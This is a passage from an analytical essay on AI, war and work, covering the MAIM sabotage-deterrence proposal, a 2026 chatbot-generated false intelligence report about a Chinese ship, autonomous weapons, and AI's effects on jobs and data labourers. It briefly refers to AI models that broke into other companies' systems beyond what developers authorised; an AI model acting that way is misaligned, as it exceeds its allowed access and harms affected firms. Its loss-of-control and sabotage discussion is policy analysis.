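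A country with a technical lead must also turn it into equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany made better use of it in the Second. A design for a perfect missile shield would be of little use to a country that could not build the shield quickly.

The best answer to these doubts is that one side's lead might grow too fast for spies or factories to matter. If each generation of AI finds much better ways to train the next, a lead of a few months could become a lead of many levels of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen. On this answer, however, the military case for racing depends on rapid self-improvement, which is one of the least supported premises in the case for loss of control.

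### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a race to monopolize AI would be a disaster. They also reject leaving AI companies unregulated, because that would put dangerous abilities in terrorists' hands. They reject a voluntary moratorium as well, because armies want the abilities it would rule out. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

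Suppose China sees an American project getting close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, everyone in China is in danger, and if they keep control, China faces an enemy with overwhelming power. Either way, China has a reason to disable the project, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. Each government knows that the other has this reason, so neither tries to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. They believe the great powers are already in this position.

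The threat is plausible because large data centres are hard to protect. No one can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and an insider or a hacker could still damage it. Attackers could begin by spying on a developer's phones and internal messages. They could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and later launch open cyberattacks on the cooling system or a nearby power plant. They would consider a missile strike on the data centre, or threats against targets unconnected with AI, only if these measures failed. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect missiles to be necessary.

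To maintain the stand-off, governments would have to tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and they should build data centres far from cities. They would also need inspections that could distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from a data centre running an ordinary chatbot. The stand-off is meant to allow time for verification rather than to last for decades.

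Deterrence doesn't work on terrorists, so the second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from them and from small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records who received each chip and where it went. Software inside a chip could estimate the chip's location from signal delays and shut it down if someone moved it to a forbidden country. The third part is to stay competitive, mainly by building chip factories outside Taiwan, which China might invade, and by securing a supply of drones.

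American policy goes beyond keeping chips from terrorists and tries to limit China's access to the best ones. But Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Denying a rival chips can also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to attack than one that expects to catch up.

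### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Under MAD, a state needs to know that an attack has happened and to have enough weapons left to respond, whereas MAIM requires it to act before the disaster. To do so, it must judge that a particular training run is about to produce something intolerable. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government could easily attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

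A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres might not be credible. It is easy to believe that a nuclear power would retaliate if its cities were destroyed, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one risking war to stop something that still looked harmless. They allow that a visible surge in a rival's AI might seem as grave as the Soviet missiles in Cuba, over which the United States risked nuclear war, but by then there could be very little time left. Cyberattacks are less drastic, but specialists disagree about whether they would work. If they failed, the only choices left might be to launch a missile strike or accept the rival's progress.

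The comparison with uranium has a similar weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips are the right thing to control because the computing power used to make a model correlates above 95% with its test scores. This shows that whoever has the most chips will probably have the best model at a given time, but not that a given dangerous ability will always need as many chips as it does now. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. People can also copy a finished model, which they cannot do with uranium.

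The strategy also requires governments to leave their own projects open to foreign spies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that can keep out well-funded terrorists but not the best intelligence services. They argue that stronger security would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and they say that more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. The recommendation is consistent with deterrence but awkward for a country that is also trying to stay ahead.

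AI could also destabilise the older nuclear stand-off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways this might happen. Swarms of drones could harass a country, or attack its command posts, without clearly crossing the nuclear threshold. AI-assisted intelligence could reveal where missiles and submarines are. AI advice could also leave commanders less time to think, and here they cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed a worrying tendency to escalate towards nuclear war. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that fears its forces are vulnerable could still put its missiles on a hair trigger.

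Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the limit of acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, if they thought they would otherwise lose to a rival. Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a halt share this worry.

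### Does talk of a race start one?

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were racing, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is trying to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join a race if enough Americans insist that there is one.

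A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) holds that the real race is mostly between American companies, and that many who promote the Chinese threat stand to gain from it through investment and looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has already led American politicians to give up domestic regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

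Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that, whatever politicians say, states compete because no world government protects them. A general who fears that an enemy will use AI to break into military networks will want the same ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan and reports that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. These are signs of serious competition, but they are as consistent with a contest for industrial advantage as with a race to superintelligence.

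Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to set out the choice facing two states, which makes it easier to see when talk could matter. The numbers are rough scores for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and score 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. In a single decision with these scores, talk makes no difference, and the strategists are right.

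The scores are only illustrative, however. Suppose winning alone were worth 2 instead of 4, because a state that rushed to build superintelligence might lose control of it. A should then race only if it expected B to race. The outcome would depend on what each state believed about the other, and speeches about an unstoppable Chinese effort could help start a race. If a race between them were worth less than 0, because extinction would be worse than defeat, a state should hold back even if its rival were certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that possibility aside in choosing their numbers. Whether race talk is dangerous therefore depends partly on how dangerous winning would be, and people who dismiss loss of control will tend to see less harm in such talk.

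### The false report about a Chinese ship

Nothing in this strategy would have prevented the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN's account, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September, relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

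An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, supplied by Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted signals and wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it was unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. A former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different.

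The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the result through the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the format apparently made the faulty analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This second use of AI did further damage because readers might have questioned a chatbot's answer, but the report looked as though someone had already checked it.

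Forces began to move because of the report. According to the part of CNN's account reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and called off the boarding after finding that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

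Nothing in the system guaranteed that anyone would make that check in time. Schuler reports that different parts of the American military and intelligence services use different AI tools and safety procedures, and that they have no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" depends on one of CNN's sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately answer questions either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

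The episode also tests a safeguard that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They worry that a person supervising military AI will end up clicking "accept" again and again, and suggest that approving every minor engagement may matter less than requiring explicit human approval for serious or escalatory attacks. Boarding a Chinese ship was a step of that kind, and people were making the decision. But they were relying on a false report, and their approval would have been little protection if nobody had checked the original intelligence.

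Treating military AI as a race may make it harder to defend a rule that someone must compare every AI-written finding with its sources. Officials told CNN that the United States cannot risk falling behind in military AI in case it has to fight China. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an AI strategy that promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. Checking sources takes time, and people in a hurry may regard it as one more barrier, though that does not mean the strategy caused the analyst's mistake.

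### Software that advises commanders

The chatbot in the ship incident worked as a *decision-support system*, military software that analyses information or proposes targets while a person formally decides. Such a system may combine satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations, then suggest that a building is a command post or that a man belongs to an armed group. The software can produce suggestions much faster than officers can investigate them, so the required human decision may no longer be much of a check.

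Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known example. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person decided every case, but the procedure still allowed many errors.

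Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the debate over AI and national security was neglecting armies' use of ordinary commercial models for surveillance or targeting. The debate concentrated on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments therefore discussed how much computing power should bring a model under regulation and whether companies should release models for anyone to download, but neither question covers these military uses.

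Khlaaf and her co-authors identified two further dangers. Companies train commercial models on text that includes personal information, which could help an army find or profile people, and adversaries can obtain the same models. An army that builds such a model into its systems also gives enemies new ways to attack them, for example by tampering with the model's training data. The researchers concluded that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models, and to keep personal data out of those models.

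A case from September 2026 supports their warning about adversaries. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user from using Claude to gather information on American naval forces. The user built software to track ships using public sources and collected information about military personnel. This did not require a model capable of designing a pathogen. However, much of the material was already public, and Anthropic could cut off the user because Claude runs on computers the company controls. It could not have done this with a model the user had downloaded.

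Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting, and that rules written to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic would not cover these uses. They do not show that these uses are more dangerous than such a pandemic, which could kill far more people. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, illustrates their point. It discusses drones and AI in command posts and warns about accidents, but it presents both technologies mainly as things a competitive state must acquire.

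### Weapons that select targets

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. People disagree about how much choice a weapon must exercise to meet this definition. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants to ban these weapons, discusses several borderline cases in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). A modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles over an area until someone turns on an air-defence radar, then crashes into the radar. An American anti-ship missile can choose the most valuable vessel in a group. Sparrow says that the basic ability, which doesn't require a chatbot, has existed for a long time.

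In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. Sparrow is not sure that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided to attack gas tanks, chosen a particular filling station and launched the drone towards it. The drone then recognised the propane tanks and tried to hit them. For Sparrow, the new elements were that Russia had used such a drone, that it contained a widely available Nvidia chip and that civilians had reportedly died.

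The drone was autonomous under a broad definition, because no one guided its final attack, but closer to a guided missile under a narrow one, because people had already made the important choice. A ban based on the narrow definition would leave out many weapons that armies already use, while a ban based on the broad one would cover some that they have used for years and are unlikely to give up.

Soldiers also have a practical reason for autonomy. A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy jams its radio link, so some Ukrainian drones let a person choose a tank or a soldier as the target and then pursue it on their own. A rule requiring constant human control would ban this method, which is one of the main ways to make drones work under jamming. The method would be allowed if the rule required only that a person choose the target, but so would the attack on the filling station.

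### Who can set the limits

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state or a private company does the work. A general-purpose model sold to the public still falls under the Act, but its military use does not. Constantin (2026) argues in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European developer that refused to let an army use its model in a certain way could rely only on its contract, because no AI regulator could take up the dispute. The laws of war still apply and forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but they do not specify how an army should test a chatbot before an analyst uses it.

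Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The talks operate by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The General Assembly does not need consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with Russia among the opponents, for a resolution that called for more consultations but did not ban anything. Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. Many supporters of such a treaty want it to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict other autonomous weapons. That would still leave out most decision-support systems, because a person formally chooses the target.

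The United States relies largely on the Pentagon's own policies to govern military AI. A 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons only if commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Separate principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. A defence secretary can change such policies more easily than Congress can change a law. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the annual defence bill for 2027 to require the Pentagon to uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI.

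Without such a law, one of the main attempts to set limits has come from a supplier, Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of its negotiations with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei insisted that there be no autonomous weapons and no domestic surveillance. He rejected the Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses", because American law permits some domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, unlike a company's chief executive, answer to voters and courts for how they fight. An army also cannot easily plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. Anthropic's best reply is that the law lags behind the technology, so "lawful" covers uses that legislators never considered. Both sides are arguing over what the military may do with these models, which Congress has not decided. If it had, less would depend on what a company was willing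 to sell.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation, ruling that it was retaliation. Another case was still pending before an appeals court in Washington on 10 September. Emil Michael of the Pentagon called the Washington case the more important one and accused Anthropic of shopping for a favourable court in California.

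Lin's ruling limits how the government may punish a supplier, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying from that supplier. Michael said his department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of September. Anthropic can refuse to take part in a use of AI it objects to, but it can't prevent that use if another company will supply the software.

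### Replies from people who fear extinction

Some people who fear extinction from AI also actively oppose military AI. The alignment researcher Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons and still ranks extinction as the greater danger. His case shows that worrying about superintelligence doesn't have to make someone indifferent to weapons that exist now, though it isn't evidence of how the public or a legislature behaves. Someone who considers extinction the greater danger may still find that refusing to work on a weapon is the most useful thing they can do this year.

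The journalist Kelsey Piper replies instead that faster AI progress worsens military harms too. An army that receives a new model every few months has little time to learn how the last one fails. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. The same is true of officers who must test a targeting system or write rules for its use. If Piper is right, people who want to slow AI because they fear extinction and people who oppose automated warfare share an interest in slower progress.

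That common interest has limits. A pause in training more capable models would leave armies with the existing ones, and if it bound only companies, armies could also adapt them. The Harpy shows that an autonomous weapon needs little intelligence. The analyst who misread the Chinese ship's cargo used a chatbot that was available in the spring of 2026. Slower progress after that would not have corrected the report, but a requirement to label AI-written findings and check them against the original manifest might have.

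## Harms to workers when AI works as intended

Harm to workers usually doesn't require an AI system to make an error, as the chatbot that sent American forces towards the Chinese ship did, or to go beyond what its developers authorised, as the models that broke into other companies' systems did. If a company buys a chatbot that handles customers' complaints well, it may stop hiring people to do that work. A safety test would reveal no fault, because the chatbot does what its developer promised and its buyer wanted. The people who would otherwise have had those jobs have no say in the decision.

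The labour critique starts from cases where an AI system does what the people in charge of it want and workers are harmed. Researchers who worry about loss of control look for a gap between what a system does and what the people in charge want. Closing that gap does not help workers whose interests conflict with those of the people in charge, and it may hurt them, since a more reliable system is better at replacing or watching people. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as concerned only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. That definition leaves out the loss of livelihoods caused by a system that works as intended.

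### Freelancers and moderators

Freelance writers and programmers were among the first to lose work. A client can ask ChatGPT for a product description or a short program without having to dismiss anyone. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Demirci and others of online job posts. After ChatGPT appeared, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out.

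Job losses also weaken the bargaining position of people who still have work. The economist Gene Sperling, whom Irwin and Brown (2026) quote in *1m+ missing jobs*, points out that workers in a tight job market are more likely to have several offers and can demand better wages and conditions. When offers are scarce, employers can pay less. Freelancers may show a small effect of this kind. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), those in the occupations that ChatGPT affected most lost 2% of their orders and 5% of their wages. Pay could have fallen more than orders because clients were able to negotiate lower rates, though a shift to smaller jobs might have the same result.

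Monitoring is a second kind of harm, and it affects content moderators, who decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. Many work for outsourcing firms in Africa. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, describe how these firms set a time limit or an accuracy target for each task and may dismiss workers who miss it or cut their pay. Software that reports a moderator for taking too long over a video of a killing is working as intended. Human managers act on the data in these firms, while on platforms that hand out small tasks online, algorithms also manage the workers, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*.

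The clearest evidence of poor pay and conditions comes from the same industry. AI developers need people to label examples and pick out material that a model should not produce, and moderators' decisions also become training data for automated filters. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 large firms doing such work across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. They cite a *Time* investigation that found that Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, paid Kenyan employees less than $2 an hour to classify disturbing content to train ChatGPT. The 81 workers they surveyed described short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, and members of a moderators' union, some of whom say that employers dismissed them for their activism, helped write the questions.

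Contracts from the employers' own files are harder to dispute, though this evidence comes from only four cases. Tighanimine and colleagues helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria use the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. By their reading, it also protects people outside Europe if their data passes into or out of the EU. The companies handed over employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the workers had never had copies of. The contracts did not specify the type of content the workers would handle.

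Outside pressure can improve such jobs, at least for a while. When Fairwork, a project that rates employers, first assessed Sama, the company met none of Fairwork's standards for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its score had fallen to 3 by the next assessment. The work can also pay well. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) included 19 moderators in the United States, 17 of whom handled images of child abuse, and 58% of the group earned at least $90,000 a year. Living costs explain only part of the difference from pay in Kenya.

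### The case for making work a safety priority

In a paper presented as a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hazra and colleagues argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be "the systematic disruption of human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". They support this with six claims.

Competition between developers leads to hasty releases that later harm society, partly by making jobs insecure, so that people struggle to plan their saving and spending. Automation favours highly skilled workers and displaces others faster than they can adapt. AI firms concentrate wealth because a skill loses value once a machine can supply it cheaply, and that loss falls on people who live on wages, not on owners of capital. Poorer countries come to depend on AI that others build. People who rely on AI learn less. In one experiment, students who relied on GPT-4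 during mathematics practice did worse when they worked alone. Developers also train models on the work of writers and artists without permission or payment, then sell products that compete with them.

Hazra and colleagues want governments to expand unemployment insurance, safety nets and retraining, and to make developers watermark AI output and disclose their training data. They also want more competition, more open models, and reliable ways to tell whether a person or a machine wrote something. They think workers should lobby on AI policy alongside developers, so that the largest companies do not shape the rules alone. They do not propose slowing AI down, because they expect development would then move elsewhere.

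Their most specific proposal is to pay creators using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory. To calculate it, one would add the contributors' works to the training data one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each work improves the result. A contributor's share is the average improvement from their work. With millions of contributors, no one could calculate this exactly, so a real scheme would need approximations. Royalties would also make training more expensive, which a giant company can afford more easily than a new competitor, so this proposal works against the one for more competition.

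The paper's weakest step is its move from saying these harms are serious to saying AI safety should prioritise them. Hazra and colleagues answer the objection that extinction has the highest stakes by saying that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe and that people judge distant risks badly. They support the second point by citing Swoboda and colleagues on "human frailty", but that argument is about how AI comes to do harm, not how people judge risks, and Swoboda and colleagues criticise it. Hazra and colleagues then call their position "balanced" and ask for an additional focus on work, which is easier to defend but is no longer a claim about what should come first. To support that claim, they would have to show that an hour of a safety researcher's time does more good when spent on harms to workers than on loss of control, and several of their main proposals are jobs for governments.

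They also present the objection that markets will create new kinds of work, as happened after the Industrial Revolution, but they do not rebut it. Answering it would require evidence about the whole labour market, and little was available when they wrote.

### What has happened to employment

El Louadi classes job displacement as an observable AI risk and misaligned superintelligence as a speculative one. As evidence of displacement, he cites a figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is itself a forecast. Economists call an occupation *exposed* if AI could do much of its work or speed it up, whether or not anyone has lost a job.

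In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked the US payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap, the study's best-known number, comes from growth in the other occupations, and the fall in the exposed ones came mostly from less hiring, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.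 A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) reaches a similar result in its November 2026 version, using a national household survey instead of payrolls. It scores how much each occupation's exposure to AI rose from the years before chatbots to today's agents. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points that exposure rose on a 100-point scale, roughly the difference between an average office occupation and an average computing one. Total employment in these occupations did not fall, and graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs. The decline among young workers was mostly among those without degrees, and it was mostly in office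 and customer service jobs, with little of it in software, which gets most of the attention.

AI may also have harmed new graduates. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored each college subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to take, so that later decisions about AI could not affect the score. The September version of their US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating Into Disruption*, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed new graduates and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying industries.

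Unemployment figures can easily miss people who settle for worse jobs, because they are still employed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. They found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

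Data on unemployment claims have a similar gap, since people who have never been hired usually cannot claim. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### How much of it is due to AI

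The timing of ChatGPT's release makes it hard for economists to isolate its effect on hiring. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back, and interest rates were rising faster than they had in decades. Either could have reduced hiring in the occupations that AI affects most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. The gap between young workers remained when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. It shrank when they allowed for how much education each occupation requires. Education requirements might be a rival explanation, or they might be the reason AI affects those jobs. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. They therefore present their findings as descriptive, not as estimates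 of AI's effect. Dominski and colleagues found no comparable pattern between 2017 and 2022, which counts in favour of AI as the cause, but fully accounting for remote work cut their estimated decline by up to half.

Most of these studies compare occupations that AI could affect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead compared Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not. It linked a 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The number of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but the firms that adopted chatbots were not driving the decline.

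That finding counts against the claim that AI is behind the disappearance of entry-level jobs, but it has two limits. The records stop in December 2024, about a year before AI agents came into wide use at work. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't also misses anything that affects both, for example if a firm without AI loses customers to a competitor that has it and stops hiring. The chatbots of the time may also have saved too little work to affect hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated the average saving at 3% of working time.

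A falling share of junior staff doesn't necessarily mean that companies employ fewer of them. In a much larger study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of companies that had not. Junior employees became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because those affiliates employed more senior people rather than fewer junior ones.

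Larger headline numbers tend to rest on weaker comparisons. Irwin and Brown report researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the difference. The October 2026 update from Yale's Budget Lab, summarised in EconoTimes's *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. Even the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, concluded in *Class of 2026* that exposure to AI did not appear to be causing young graduates' difficulties.

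The findings on wages conflict. Edlich and Slok (2026), analysts at the investment firm Apollo, report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023 while employment held steady. They infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which employers changed how many people they hired but not base pay. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives a reason to distrust simple wage comparisons. It estimates that pay in exposed occupations grew 6.5 percentage points less than elsewhere, but 3.9 points of that gap, about 60%, already existed between 2015 and 2019, too early for AI chatbots to have caused it.

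Little evidence supports the claim that AI has already destroyed jobs across the economy. Fewer young Americans are entering occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody can yet tell how large a part. The evidence about moderators and data labellers avoids this uncertainty because AI companies and platforms pay for that work, so no one has to estimate what would have happened without those companies.

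### "Jobs can come back"

People who put extinction first reply that these harms, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Someone who loses a job can find another, and a government can raise benefits or repeal a bad law.

Critics answer that a harm can be reversible in principle and still never be reversed. Senior staff usually begin as junior staff, and the economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. An employer that stopped training people for ten years could not make up for it by hiring in the eleventh. Moderators' psychological injuries may last long after their contracts end. Some critics add that people whose labour nobody needs would have little leverage to win back what they had lost.

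Extinction, unlike unemployment, is irreversible, which is a good reason to count it as far worse than even severe unemployment. An extra dollar may still do more good if it goes to a data labeller than to preventing extinction, because AI companies already know how to raise pay.

### "That is what unions are for"

Another reply is that workers already have labour law, unions and welfare states to protect them, while few institutions exist to prevent loss of control. Alignment researchers also have no special knowledge of unemployment insurance. Hazra and colleagues give this view some support, since one of their examples of successful protection is the Writers Guild of America, a union that negotiated limits on AI in scriptwriting.

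Critics answer that these institutions fit some workers much better than others. Unemployment insurance helps people who have lost a job, but the main change in the American data is that employers are not hiring young people in the first place. Moderators in Kenya work on short contracts for a firm whose client is on another continent, and they had to use European privacy law to see their terms of employment. Tighanimine and colleagues write that when the moderator Daniel Motaung demanded better conditions, Sama, its client Meta and another contractor, Majorel, acted together against the workers who joined him. They also report that Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang ran when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, left Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

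Critics also say that developers make some of the relevant decisions before any union or regulator is involved. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) argues that design choices can contribute to harm at work even when no one intends it. A developer can build a tool to take over a task or to help a person do it, and in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, young workers fared worse mainly where people used AI to take over tasks. Buyers also strongly influence that choice, so better design could not replace labour law or the worker-protection bills now before legislatures. But people inside AI companies can influence the choice too, much as they can influence how a model responds to correction.

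### "They warn about jobs too"

The most prominent people warning of extinction have also talked about job losses, so it is hard to accuse them of using extinction to change the subject. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Employment data so far show nothing nearly as alarming, although the period he gave runs until 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

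Critics reply that warning about job losses does not protect workers. Amodei's forecast describes unemployment as something AI will cause, when it would result from decisions by companies that sell AI and companies that buy it. The forecast may also serve as advertising, since an employer who hears that a product can replace half of its junior staff may want to buy it. Mass unemployment is also only one of the harms in question. The African moderators have jobs because of AI, and Pidoux and colleagues found that they do not object to the work itself but want recognition for their skill and better conditions.

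## Who gains when extinction sets the agenda

A forecast that AI will take half of all junior office jobs can also serve as an advertisement, and critics say the same of forecasts of extinction. They usually make three other charges, which need different evidence: that talk of extinction turns company insiders into the experts governments consult, that it favours licences and costly safety rules that large companies can afford but smaller rivals cannot, and that it shifts blame for accidents from the company to "the AI".

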